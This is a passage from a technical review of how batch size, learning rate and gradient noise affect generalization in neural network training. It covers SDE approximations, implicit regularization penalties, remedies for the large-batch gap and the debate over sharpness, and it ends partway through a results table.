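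Smith and Le argued that the gradient pulls the weights towards deep minima while noise pushes them towards broad ones, so an intermediate noise scale should give the best test accuracy. They tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained on only 1,000 MNIST images so that full-batch training was practical. They used a learning rate of 1.0 and momentum, but no regularization. They trained for 10,000 steps at each batch size from 1 to 1,000, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate size. The network did not train at all at batch sizes below about 10.

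If the best noise scale is constant, the best batch size must be proportional to η × N. Smith and Le confirmed both parts of this prediction:

- When they changed the learning rate and kept the learning rate times the number of steps at 10,000, the best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. Above a learning rate of about 3, the peak accuracy itself fell, which they attributed to steps too large for the SDE.
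- When they changed the size of the training set and kept the learning rate and the number of steps fixed, the best batch size rose in proportion to N for sets larger than about 20,000 images. The large-batch gap also became less pronounced.

The second result means that the optimum temperature depends on the size of the training set. If the training set doubles, the optimum noise scale stays the same but the optimum temperature halves.

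Momentum also raises the noise scale, to about η × N / (B × (1 − m)), where m is the fraction of the previous update that carries over. With m = 0.9, each gradient contributes to later steps in the proportions 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The best batch size should therefore be ten times larger than without momentum. Smith and Le's measurements over a range of momentum values fitted the formula well.

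These experiments used a toy network without regularization. When Smith and Le added a penalty on large weights, the difference between batch size 30 and full-batch training shrank considerably. The optimum therefore depends on the other training settings.

In *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, Gomez-Uribe (2022) found a similar optimum in a more realistic setting, a ResNet with 2.8 million weights trained to convergence on CIFAR-10. Runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and random splits of the data fell along a single curve when plotted against temperature, defined as the initial learning rate divided by the batch size. As temperature increased, training loss rose steadily, while test loss fell and then rose. At the lower temperatures, nearly all runs classified every training image correctly, so the improvement on test data came from better generalization.

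### Where the continuous approximation fails

The SDE succeeds in these experiments, but its mathematical justification is weaker. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the existing proofs need extremely small learning rates. At such rates, full-batch gradient descent and SGD follow nearly the same path, so batch size would make no difference to test accuracy. The proofs therefore do not cover the runs in which small batches improve test accuracy.

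Batch size also limits how small the steps can be at a fixed temperature. Lowering the learning rate requires shrinking the batch in proportion, and a batch must contain at least one example. At the temperature of 0.1/128, the learning rate therefore cannot go below about 0.0008.

Li and colleagues got around this by artificially increasing the noise in small steps. Their method, SVAG, divides the learning rate by a number l and combines the gradients of two batches so that the average stays the same while the variance rises l-fold. For l = 5, the combination is twice the first batch's gradient minus the second's. The weights, 2 and −1, add up to 1, which preserves the average, and their squares add up to 5, which makes the variance five times as large. Five such steps have the same total noise as one ordinary SGD step. Ordinary SGD is the case l = 1, and the method provably approaches the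 SDE as l grows.

For common image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in standard settings, test accuracy hardly changed as l increased. The size of the steps was therefore not essential to good generalization in those runs, and the SDE described them well. However, the comparison covers accuracy curves, and two processes can have similar accuracy but different weights.

The SDE approximation failed at large batch sizes. The average squared length of an SGD step is η² times the sum of the squared length of the full gradient and the total variance of the batch gradient. In the SDE limit, only the variance contributes. Omitting the full-gradient term makes little difference when the variance is much larger, but the variance falls as the batch grows, so the omitted term eventually becomes significant.

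Li and colleagues turned this into a test for networks with normalization layers, such as batch normalization. The test involves training one network with a small batch until its behaviour is steady, then dividing the total variance of the batch gradient by the squared length of the full gradient. If this noise-to-signal ratio is R, the linear scaling rule must fail once the batch size has grown by a factor of more than about 2 × (1 + R), in the sense that the steady sizes of the weights, gradients or noise no longer match to within a factor of about 1.4. For example, with a ratio of 7 at batch size 64, the rule could hold up to a batch size of about 1,024.

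For a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues predicted a breakdown at batch size 1,024, and at that size SVAG did follow a different path from SGD. When the linear rule fails in this way, ordinary SGD gets worse while the SDE continues to do well, which points to coarse steps rather than weak noise as the cause. This agrees with the curvature limit on the learning rate that Smith and colleagues described. Li and colleagues also constructed an example in which the linear rule holds at every batch size although the SDE is never accurate.

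The SDE also assumes that the noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise. Most training programs shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch, so later batches depend on earlier ones. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual noise with noise that includes this dependence. Li and colleagues found that SVAG matched SGD under each sampling method they tried, so the difference may matter little for accuracy. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) accounts for the effects of step size and sampling together. For a multilayer linear network, it predicted learning curves far better than noise-free gradient flow at large learning rates and small batch sizes.

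### The pattern of the noise

Temperature describes how strong the noise is, but noise of the same strength can push the weights in different directions. SGD noise is a combination of the gradients of individual examples, so in a network with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training images, the noise at any moment can point along at most 1.2 million independent directions, fewer than 5% of the total. The noise also changes during training and vanishes wherever every example's gradient is zero.

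Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested which features of the noise matter in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*. They described a batch as a list of multipliers, one for each training example, with 1/B for examples in the batch and zero for the rest. They replaced this list with other random multipliers. In one version, these came from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the original list. In another, each example entered the batch independently with probability B/N.

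Both versions reached about the same test accuracy as SGD on a small convolutional network trained on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, a VGG-11 trained on 25,000 photographs of house numbers and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The exact distribution of the noise therefore seems unimportant. An earlier study instead drew noise separately for each weight, matching the variance of SGD's noise but not its correlations between weights, and Wu and colleagues report that this did much worse. Changing how examples are sampled leaves those correlations almost intact, because each example still affects all the weights at once.

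Li and colleagues obtained a similar result on CIFAR-10, using the same number of steps and learning rate for every run. SGD at batch size 125 reached 89.4% test accuracy. Full-batch gradient descent reached 89.3% with matching Gaussian noise and 75.5% without it. Noise probably does not explain all of this 14-point difference, because Li and colleagues attribute a sudden drop in the noise-free run to an interaction between normalization and weight decay.

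Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, found that small batches keep their advantage even when the pattern of SGD noise is buried under patternless noise. If the pattern is so important, burying it might be expected to remove that advantage. They were studying privacy, where developers can add noise to gradients to stop a model from revealing its training data, and strong guarantees require very large batches. They trained a ResNet on ImageNet for 72,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.5, adding Gaussian noise that was equally strong in all directions, the same at every batch size, and larger than the gradient itself. Small batches did better than large ones even though the large-batch runs saw many more examples.

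The weights received the added noise on top of the noise from sampling. Sander and colleagues studied how the two combine in a simplified network with 100 inputs, only five of which affected the answer. SGD found solutions closer to the correct one than gradient descent did, and adding noise in proportion to the remaining error brought SGD's solutions closer still. The ImageNet runs used the same learning rate for every batch size, so they do not show how much of the difference would remain if the rate were tuned for each one.

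### A hidden penalty on disagreement

The SDE treats noise as random fluctuation around the path of gradient descent. At a finite learning rate, noise also moves the average path. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) shows that SGD with shuffled data behaves on average as if it were minimizing a slightly different loss, which adds a penalty for differences between the examples' gradients. The derivation is short for a one-weight network trained on two examples with a batch size of 1.

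Let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the two examples' losses at the starting weight, and h₁ and h₂ their curvatures.

1. The step on example 1 moves the weight by −ηg₁.
2. At the new weight, the slope of example 2 has changed from g₂ to about g₂ − ηh₂g₁, so the second step moves the weight by −ηg₂ + η²h₂g₁.
3. The total movement is −η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁. In the opposite order, the last term is η²h₁g₂. Shuffling makes both orders equally likely, so the average of the last term is ½η²(h₂g₁ + h₁g₂).
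4. Two full-batch steps use the average slope G = (g₁ + g₂)/2 and the average curvature H = (h₁ + h₂)/2. Their total movement is −η(g₁ + g₂) + η²HG.
5. Subtracting the full-batch movement from the average SGD movement leaves −¼η²(h₁ − h₂)(g₁ − g₂).

The variance of the two slopes is V = ((g₁ − g₂)/2)². The slope of V is ½(h₁ − h₂)(g₁ − g₂), so the difference in step 5 equals −½η² × (slope of V). Two steps of gradient descent on an extra loss of (η/4) × V would produce the same movement. SGD therefore drifts towards weights at which the two examples have similar slopes.

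To illustrate the drift with numbers, suppose the slope at weight w is w − 1 for the first example and 3(w + 1) for the second. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Updates | Weight after the first step | Weight after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch twice | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Example 1, then example 2 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| Example 2, then example 1 | −0.30 | −0.17 |

The two SGD orders average −0.20, which is 0.02 further than full-batch descent. The penalty predicts the same difference. V = (w + 2)² has a slope of 4 at zero, so the extra movement is ½ × 0.1² × 4 = 0.02. The drift is toward w = −2, where the examples agree completely.

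For N examples and batches of size B, the modified loss is

loss + (η/4) × |G|² + (η/4B) × (N − B)/(N − 1) × V

where |G|² is the squared length of the full gradient and V is the average squared distance between the individual gradients and the full gradient. The middle term does not depend on batch size and is present even in full-batch training. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) derived it by comparing gradient descent with a perfectly smooth downhill path. The last term has a coefficient of a quarter of the temperature, apart from the correction for a finite training set. Full-batch training loses this term, though developers can add it to the loss explicitly.

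Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, derived a similar formula by studying how fast the gap between training and test loss grows. A full-batch step lowers the training loss more than the test loss, because the step's direction is computed from the same examples used to measure the training loss. To leading order, the expected difference between the two decreases is η/N times the total variance of the individual gradients. Roberts showed that splitting the data into two successive batches steers the weights towards regions where this difference is smaller. The paper gives no experimental results.

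The penalty and the random shaking both depend on η/B, so holding the temperature fixed cannot separate their effects. The training curves that matched at equal temperature are therefore consistent with either explanation.

The derivation describes the average over shuffles, and a single run can differ greatly from that average. It also assumes that training uses each example once per epoch. If the two-example run drew its examples independently, it would sometimes use the same one twice, and the average over all four possible sequences would be −0.18, exactly the full-batch result. The calculation also ignores higher powers of the learning rate, which add up over an epoch, so it is most reliable when the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small. For a CIFAR-10 run with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 32, that product is about 156. The penalty is also zero wherever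 every example's gradient is zero, so it can influence which perfect fit training reaches, but it doesn't favour one perfect fit over another after training reaches one.

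## Replacing the missing noise in large-batch training

If large batches do worse because they lack something that small batches provide, supplying it should close the large-batch gap. Researchers have tried extra steps, extra gradient noise and an explicit version of the penalty that noise imposes on average, and each has closed most or all of the gap in some setting. A successful fix shows only what the cause could have been, because a change to training can also raise accuracy for unrelated reasons. Experiments are more informative when they also test a nearly identical fix without the supposed missing ingredient, or apply the same fix to small batches.

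### More steps and smaller normalization groups

*Train longer, generalize better* based its fixes on measurements of how far the weights move from their starting values. At every batch size, this distance grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same distance. A large-batch run takes fewer steps in the same number of epochs, so it ends closer to where it started. The paper suggests that such a run stops before reaching wide minima, which take longer to find.

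The researchers made three changes to runs with 4,096 examples per batch, each on top of the last:

1. They raised the learning rate by the square-root rule, which multiplies it by about 5.7 when the batch grows from 128 to 4,096.
2. They computed batch normalization statistics over groups of 128 examples, while the gradient still averaged all 4,096. They called this ghost batch normalization.
3. They multiplied the number of epochs by the increase in batch size, so that both runs took the same number of steps.

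The table gives validation accuracy. The small batch was 256 for the Wide-ResNet and 128 for the other networks.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Plus small normalization groups | Plus more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
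| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

Changing the learning rate alone recovered between 16% and 60% of the gap. Small normalization groups added almost three points for VGG and about a tenth of a point for the shallow CIFAR-100 network. With the extra epochs, the large batch matched or beat the small one on every network except the Wide-ResNet, where it fell 0.13 points short.

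The paper concludes that the gap comes from too few steps, not from the batch size itself. But the runs that closed the gap also used the square-root rule, which gave each step as much noise as in the small-batch runs. Separating the effect of the extra steps from that of the noise would require a run with the extra steps but the original learning rate.

Another result suggests that the higher learning rate helped by adding noise. The researchers got similar accuracy when they multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with a mean of 1 instead of raising the rate. This increases the noise but leaves the average step unchanged. Dropout and label noise, which add randomness in a different pattern across the weights, did not reduce the gap.

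The large-batch runs that closed the gap used 16 or 32 times as much computation as the small-batch runs. The small-batch runs got no extra training, although the paper reports that training longer at the initial high learning rate improves final accuracy. A batch of 4,096 can therefore match a standard small-batch run, but it may not match the best one. This is compatible with the gap that Smith and colleagues found at an equal number of steps.

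### Adding noise with a second batch

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, raised the noise without changing the learning rate or the batch size. At each step they drew two batches and combined their gradients as

α × (first gradient) + (1 − α) × (second gradient)

This keeps the average gradient the same but multiplies the noise variance by α² + (1 − α)². Li and colleagues used the same combination in SVAG, but also lowered the learning rate to keep the total noise constant.

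If only the strength of the noise matters, a batch of B examples with this extra noise should behave like a batch of B/(α² + (1 − α)²). Mori and Ueda trained networks with the extra noise at a batch size of 5,000 and several values of α, and compared them with networks trained normally at batch sizes from 100 to 5,000. Every run used Adam at its default settings and continued until the training loss reached 0.001, so all the networks fitted the training data about equally well. They averaged the accuracies over ten runs.

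| Network and data | Best ordinary result | Best result at 5,000 with added noise | Batch size with equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 90.17% (batch size 900) | 90.35% (α = 3) | 385 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 88.05% (batch size 100) | 88.26% (α = 10) | 28 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.40% (batch size 600) | 61.53% (α = 5) | 122 |

Mori and Ueda report that large batches with added noise outperform small ones. The differences are at most 0.2 points, which is close to the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that the added noise closed the gap.

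The best noise level was also two to five times higher than that of the best small batch. Mori and Ueda attribute this to the shape of the noise. In a small batch, a single unusual example can dominate the gradient, while the noise in an average over 5,000 examples is close to a bell curve. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that the exact distribution hardly matters. Simpler explanations are also possible. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary batch size was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller batch might have done better. Adam also takes shorter steps when gradients are noisier, so adding noise changed the step length too.

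### Full-batch training without gradient noise

*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* tested whether good accuracy requires gradient noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in one batch. To keep batch normalization from adding randomness, the researchers computed its statistics over fixed blocks of 128 images.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
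|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Plus a gradient penalty over blocks of 128 and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with blocks of 32 for the penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, so a single step cannot move the weights too far. With clipping, the full-batch run reached about the same training loss as SGD. The changes up to that point had recovered 18.4 of the 20.3 missing points, so most of the original drop came from poor optimization. The remaining 1.9 points were a difference in generalization, since the two runs fitted the training data about equally well.

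The penalty closed the rest of the gap. It explicitly adds the term that SGD imposes implicitly, which is the average squared length of the blocks' gradients multiplied by a quarter of the learning rate. Suppose a model has one weight, and two blocks give slopes of 3 and −3. The full gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent stops. But the average squared slope is 9, so the penalty keeps moving the weight towards a value where both slopes are small.

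The penalty and the clipping were both necessary. Accuracy was 91.1% with the penalty but no clipping, and 93.8% with clipping and the doubled learning rate but no penalty.

Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD changed accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, less than the variation between runs. We would expect this if small batches already supply the penalty, but it is not conclusive. Label smoothing, which does not imitate gradient noise, also helped only large batches in the ImageNet experiments of Shallue and colleagues.

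The runs in the table still used random cropping and mirroring. To remove that randomness as well, the researchers made ten altered copies of the data set in advance and trained on all 500,000 images in every step. This full-batch run reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for SGD on the same images. Without cropping or mirroring, the full-batch run reached 89.2%, and SGD with a retuned learning rate reached 90.1%. The recipe also matched or beat SGD on two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet, another image classifier, without further tuning.

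These results refute the claim that good generalization requires random batches. They also count against the idea that generalization depends on the number of steps, because SGD took 39 times as many steps as the full-batch run. But the form and strength of the penalty came from the theory of SGD noise, so its success supports the view that noise helps by imposing such a penalty. Small batches also impose it with far less computation. The full-batch run made ten times as many passes through the data, and the penalty required a second gradient calculation in each pass, so the run took about 20 times as much computation as SGD.

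Simple noise was a poor substitute for the noise of small-batch training. Adding noise directly to the gradients lowered the baseline's accuracy from 75.4% to 61.4%, while multiplying the gradients by random factors raised it only to 79.3%. Noise that matched the pattern of SGD noise did much better in Li and colleagues' equal-step runs.

### Which penalties work

A penalty might work simply because it restrains the network, whatever its form. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (Novack, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing several penalties on a ResNet-18 with a batch size of 5,120. They split each batch into micro-batches of 128 examples and computed the penalty on each one. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

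An example's gradient is the product of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the network's weights, and a loss factor, which measures how strongly the loss responds to the outputs. The loss factor is largest when the prediction is badly wrong. The gradient penalty and the Fisher penalty use both factors, but the Fisher penalty draws the labels from the network's own predictions. The two Jacobian penalties replace the loss factor with equal or random class weights.

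| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 128 | 92.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% | 93.7% |
| Batch size 5,120 | 90.0% | 66.5% | 27.7% | 90.4% |
| Plus gradient penalty | 92.0% | 70.2% | 37.8% | 92.8% |
| Plus Fisher penalty | 91.8% | 71.2% | 40.3% | 93.7% |
| Plus Jacobian penalty, equal weights | 90.4% | 66.0% | 22.9% | 91.8% |
| Plus Jacobian penalty, random weights | 90.5% | 66.4% | 26.1% | 92.1% |

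The gradient and Fisher penalties closed all or most of the gap on all four data sets. The Jacobian penalties recovered about half of it on SVHN, little on CIFAR-10 and nothing on the other two. General regularisation is therefore not enough to close the gap, and the benefit seems to depend on how wrong the network is about each example.

Micro-batch size also mattered. When Novack and colleagues raised it from 128 to 2,560 on CIFAR-100, both penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Averaging over a large micro-batch cancels most of the differences between examples' gradients, so little remains to penalize. The exception was the Fisher penalty on Tiny-ImageNet, which still reached 37.7% accuracy with the larger micro-batches.

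The same effect appears in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that moves the weights slightly uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. SAM works better when each micro-batch makes its own uphill move. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, showed that a simplified version of SAM behaves on average as if it were minimizing

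loss + (ρ/2) × |G|² + (ρ/2m) × V

where ρ sets the size of the uphill move, m is the micro-batch size, and |G|² and V are the squared length of the full gradient and the variance of the examples' gradients, as before. The last term has the same form as SGD's implicit penalty.

In ordinary SGD, a smaller batch strengthens both the penalty and the random noise in the weight updates. In SAM, smaller micro-batches strengthen the penalty but leave the noise about the same, because each update still averages over the whole batch. Test accuracy still improves as the micro-batches shrink, which suggests that the penalty is responsible for the improvement. When all the examples share one uphill move, the variance term disappears and SAM helps little or not at all. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, this form of SAM lowered average full-batch accuracy from 87.4% to 68.8%,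 with large differences between runs.

### Fixes that work by another route

Novack and colleagues also closed the gap on CIFAR-10 without a penalty. Their method, grafting, took each step in the direction of the large-batch gradient but set its length from the gradient of one micro-batch. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for small-batch training. However, the size of its micro-batch gradients over the course of training did not resemble that of a small-batch run, whereas with the successful penalties it did. The CIFAR-10 results alone support equally well the explanation that large batches lack a penalty and the explanation that their steps have the wrong length.

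Results on CIFAR-100 distinguished between the two explanations, at least for the ResNet-18. Grafting reached 68.4%, against 71.2% for small batches and 66.2% for large ones, while the Fisher penalty closed the gap completely. Like grafting, steps of fixed length succeeded on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100. The same was true of a method that adds noise and then partly cancels it at the next step. It had beaten small batches on CIFAR-10 in an earlier study, but the best of six settings reached only 67.5% on CIFAR-100. With a VGG-16, however, grafting recovered 7.5 of the 8.3 missing points on CIFAR-100, so the outcome depends on the network as well as the data.

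The comparisons in *Tula* show the same dependence on the network. LARS, which adjusts the step length for each layer, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 64.7% to 86.8% on ImageNet at batch size 4,096, but lowered a VGG-11's from 70.2% to 48.6% on CIFAR-100. Post-local SGD, in which processors train separately for part of the run and periodically average their weights, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 62.6% to 85.7% at batch size 1,024 but did not help the ResNet-50. Some of these differences may be due to poor tuning, since scaling up the learning rate alone reduced two of the four networks to 5% accuracy. Even so, inferring the cause of the gap from the best fix would give a different answer for each network.

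### Ordinary test sets and distribution shift

Nearly all of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test sets, so they do not show that the same fixes close a gap under distribution shift. There is no obvious reason for the penalty to discourage spurious correlations. It favours weights at which the training examples' gradients agree, and if every square in the training set is red, the squares' gradients will agree in pushing the model to use colour.

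Luo and colleagues did include one kind of mismatch, by training on CIFAR-10 with randomly changed labels and testing with correct ones. SAM beat SGD when 20% to 60% of the labels were wrong, but at 80% its accuracy was 37.7%, against 46.5% for SGD. The training and test images came from the same distribution, so these results provide little evidence about shifts in the images, such as blur or a change of hospital.

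Some recent work does measure OOD performance, but it adds noise to the training data instead of trying to repair large-batch training. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) alternates between clean and noisy epochs, and reports gains on all three kinds of test data named in its title. This noise changes the examples themselves, whereas a small batch changes only which examples contribute to each step.

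*Noise Injection* (2025) reports that adding noise when training on small data sets narrows the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In one experiment, noise raised the OOD score from 0.661 to 0.713 but lowered the in-distribution score from 0.895 to 0.790, so about two-thirds of the narrowing came from worse in-distribution performance.

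## Whether small batches find flatter minima

The best-known explanation of the large-batch gap is that small batches lead to flatter minima, and that flatter minima generalize better. Either claim could be true without the other. Experiments largely support the first claim when every batch size uses the same learning rate, but changing the learning rate can reverse the result. When only the batch size changes, flatter minima often have better test results, but many other ways of making a solution flatter do not improve accuracy.

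### Two measures of sharpness

Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained weights for the highest training loss. Each weight w could move by up to ε × (|w| + 1) in either direction, where ε was 0.001 or 0.0005. They defined

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

For example, if the loss is 0.01 at the solution and 2.03 at the worst point in the box, the sharpness is 200.

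This measure is closely related to λ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The highest loss within a small ball of radius r around a minimum lies in the direction of greatest curvature and exceeds the loss at the minimum by about ½ × λ × r². If the search covered such a ball instead of a box, the sharpness of two solutions with the same loss would be proportional to λ. Keskar and colleagues considered eigenvalues too computationally demanding for their networks, but most later studies measure λ directly.

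The table gives their results for ε = 0.001, averaged over five runs.

| Network and data | Sharpness, batch size 256 | Sharpness, batch of a tenth of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.2 | 205 | 167 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 1.4 | 311 | 223 |
| AlexNet-style, CIFAR-10 | 28.6 | 707 | 25 |
| VGG-style, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 925 | 107 |
| AlexNet-style, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 259 | 9 |
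| VGG-style, CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 422 | 33 |

The large-batch solution was much sharper than the small-batch one in every case. It was still 12 to 84 times as sharp when the search covered only 100 randomly chosen dimensions. But the loss around large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions.

A larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger generalization gap. On MNIST, the large-batch solution was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one but lost only 0.2 points of test accuracy. For the VGG-style network on CIFAR-100, the large-batch solution was 33 times as sharp and lost 5.3 points.

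Keskar and colleagues suggested that gradient noise in small-batch training moves the weights out of sharp minima, so that they settle only in a minimum flat enough for the noise not to dislodge them. In their account, the noise in large-batch training is too weak to do this, so the weights stay in the first minimum they reach.

### The edge of stability

Sharpness changes throughout training, though that account treats it as a fixed property of the valley where training ends. In full-batch training, the learning rate largely determines the level at which sharpness stops rising. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that λ rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value.

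Each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by (1 − ηc), where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. Once c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. This limit also caps the learning rate in Smith and colleagues' curvature-dominated regime.

If the curvature were constant, the jumps would grow forever. In a real network, they grow for a while and the training loss briefly spikes, but then the sharpness stops rising because the curvature varies along the valley. At a distance x up the wall, the loss is higher by about ½ × λ × x², and gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving along the valley to a place where λ is smaller. Bigger jumps therefore push the sharpness down until the jumps shrink again.

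Cohen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate partway through training, from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again, stopping only at the new threshold. It can rise much higher when there is no threshold. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228.

The sharpness of a full-batch solution therefore depends heavily on the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that it affects generalization.

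### How noise lowers the sharpness

With small batches, sharpness also rises during training, but it levels off below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) explain why in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* and call this shortfall the stochastic sharpness gap.

Their theory follows two quantities. One is x, the distance of the weights from the valley floor along the direction of greatest curvature. The other is y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, which is negative when the sharpness is below the threshold. Substituting 2/η + y for the curvature turns the multiplier (1 − ηc) into −(1 + ηy), so

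new x = −(1 + ηy) × x − η × (gradient noise along this direction)

average change in y = η × (α − ½ × β × x²)

Here α is the rate at which gradient descent would raise the sharpness if there were no jumps, and β sets how strongly the jumps push it down. After a while, the averages stop changing, which fixes the sharpness:

1. The average of y is constant only if the average of x² is 2α/β.
2. The average of x² is constant only if it equals (1 + ηy)² times itself plus η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the direction of greatest curvature.
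3. For small ηy, (1 + ηy)² is about 1 + 2ηy. Solving for y gives −ηβσ²/(4α).

The sharpness therefore settles at about

2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

Noise keeps adding to the jumps, but α and β determine their average size, so a lower sharpness has to shrink them back. For example, suppose that η is 0.01 and noise adds 2% to x² at each step. The multiplier 1 + ηy must be about 0.99 to remove that 2%, so the sharpness settles about 1 below the threshold of 200.

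Since σ² falls roughly as 1/B, the gap should too. Liao and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a learning rate of 0.01 at every batch size. The sharpness settled at 190.8 with a batch size of 50, 207.4 with 1,000, and 207.8 with the full batch. Full-batch sharpness usually ends slightly above the threshold. The difference was larger in a convolutional network, where the sharpness was 131 with a batch size of 50 and 202 with the full batch.

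The gap shrank slightly faster than predicted, roughly as 1/B^1.27. The measured noise along the direction of greatest curvature also fell faster than 1/B, roughly as 1/B^1.21, which explains most of the difference. One likely reason is that a batch of 1,000 was a fifth of the training set, so the correction for a finite training set reduced its noise further.

The formula treats α and β as constant, and its predictions of the gap's absolute size are sensitive to how α is measured. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for how the gap changes with batch size than for the exact formula. The differences are far smaller than those in Keskar and colleagues' table, but the networks, optimizers and sharpness measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

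### When small batches are sharper

The formula also suggests that large batches should end up flatter than small ones if the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size. Because σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, the term that noise subtracts depends on the temperature, η/B. Raising η in proportion to B leaves the temperature unchanged but lowers the threshold, 2/η.

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2023), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton trained a VGG-11 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. In one set of runs, they used batch sizes of 100, 200 and 500 with learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, which all give the same temperature (the ratio of learning rate to batch size). The smallest batch gave the sharpest solutions, yet test accuracy was about the same at all three sizes, so temperature predicted accuracy in these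 runs but sharpness did not. A ResNet showed the same pattern.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that the noise itself can also favour sharper solutions. They start from the fact that SGD, on average, implicitly penalises differences between the examples' gradients. Reducing those differences usually, but not always, reduces sharpness.

Suppose a network predicts two numbers for each example and is trained on labels with random errors. Let a and b measure how strongly the first and second outputs respond to changes in the weights. With squared error, the total curvature is about a² + b². The variance of the gradients is about a² times the error variance of the first label, plus b² times that of the second. Suppose also, for illustration, that a × b is always 1, so the network can lower a only by raising b.

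- If both labels have an error variance of 1, the gradient variance is a² + b². It is lowest at a = b = 1, which is also the flattest solution, with a total curvature of 2.
- If the variances are 16 and 1, the gradient variance is 16a² + b². It is lowest at a = ½ and b = 2, where the total curvature is 4.25.

In the second case, the solution with the least noise is more than twice as sharp as the flattest one. For deep linear networks, Xu and colleagues proved that SGD reaches the flattest solution only if the label errors are equally large for all outputs and uncorrelated between them. Otherwise it can reach arbitrarily sharp ones. In experiments with fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, sharpness rose as the errors became more unequal. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch training stopped the rise.

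They suggest that language models may be affected, because a word such as "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns. But their theory assumes small learning rates and does not cover the edge of stability. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch training at the same learning rate, except possibly when label noise is unequal.

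### Sharpness and the train-test gap

Whether flatter solutions generalize better is a separate question. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) provides some of the most detailed recent measurements, comparing λ with the train-test gap (test loss minus training loss) in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Train-test gap in loss |
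|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
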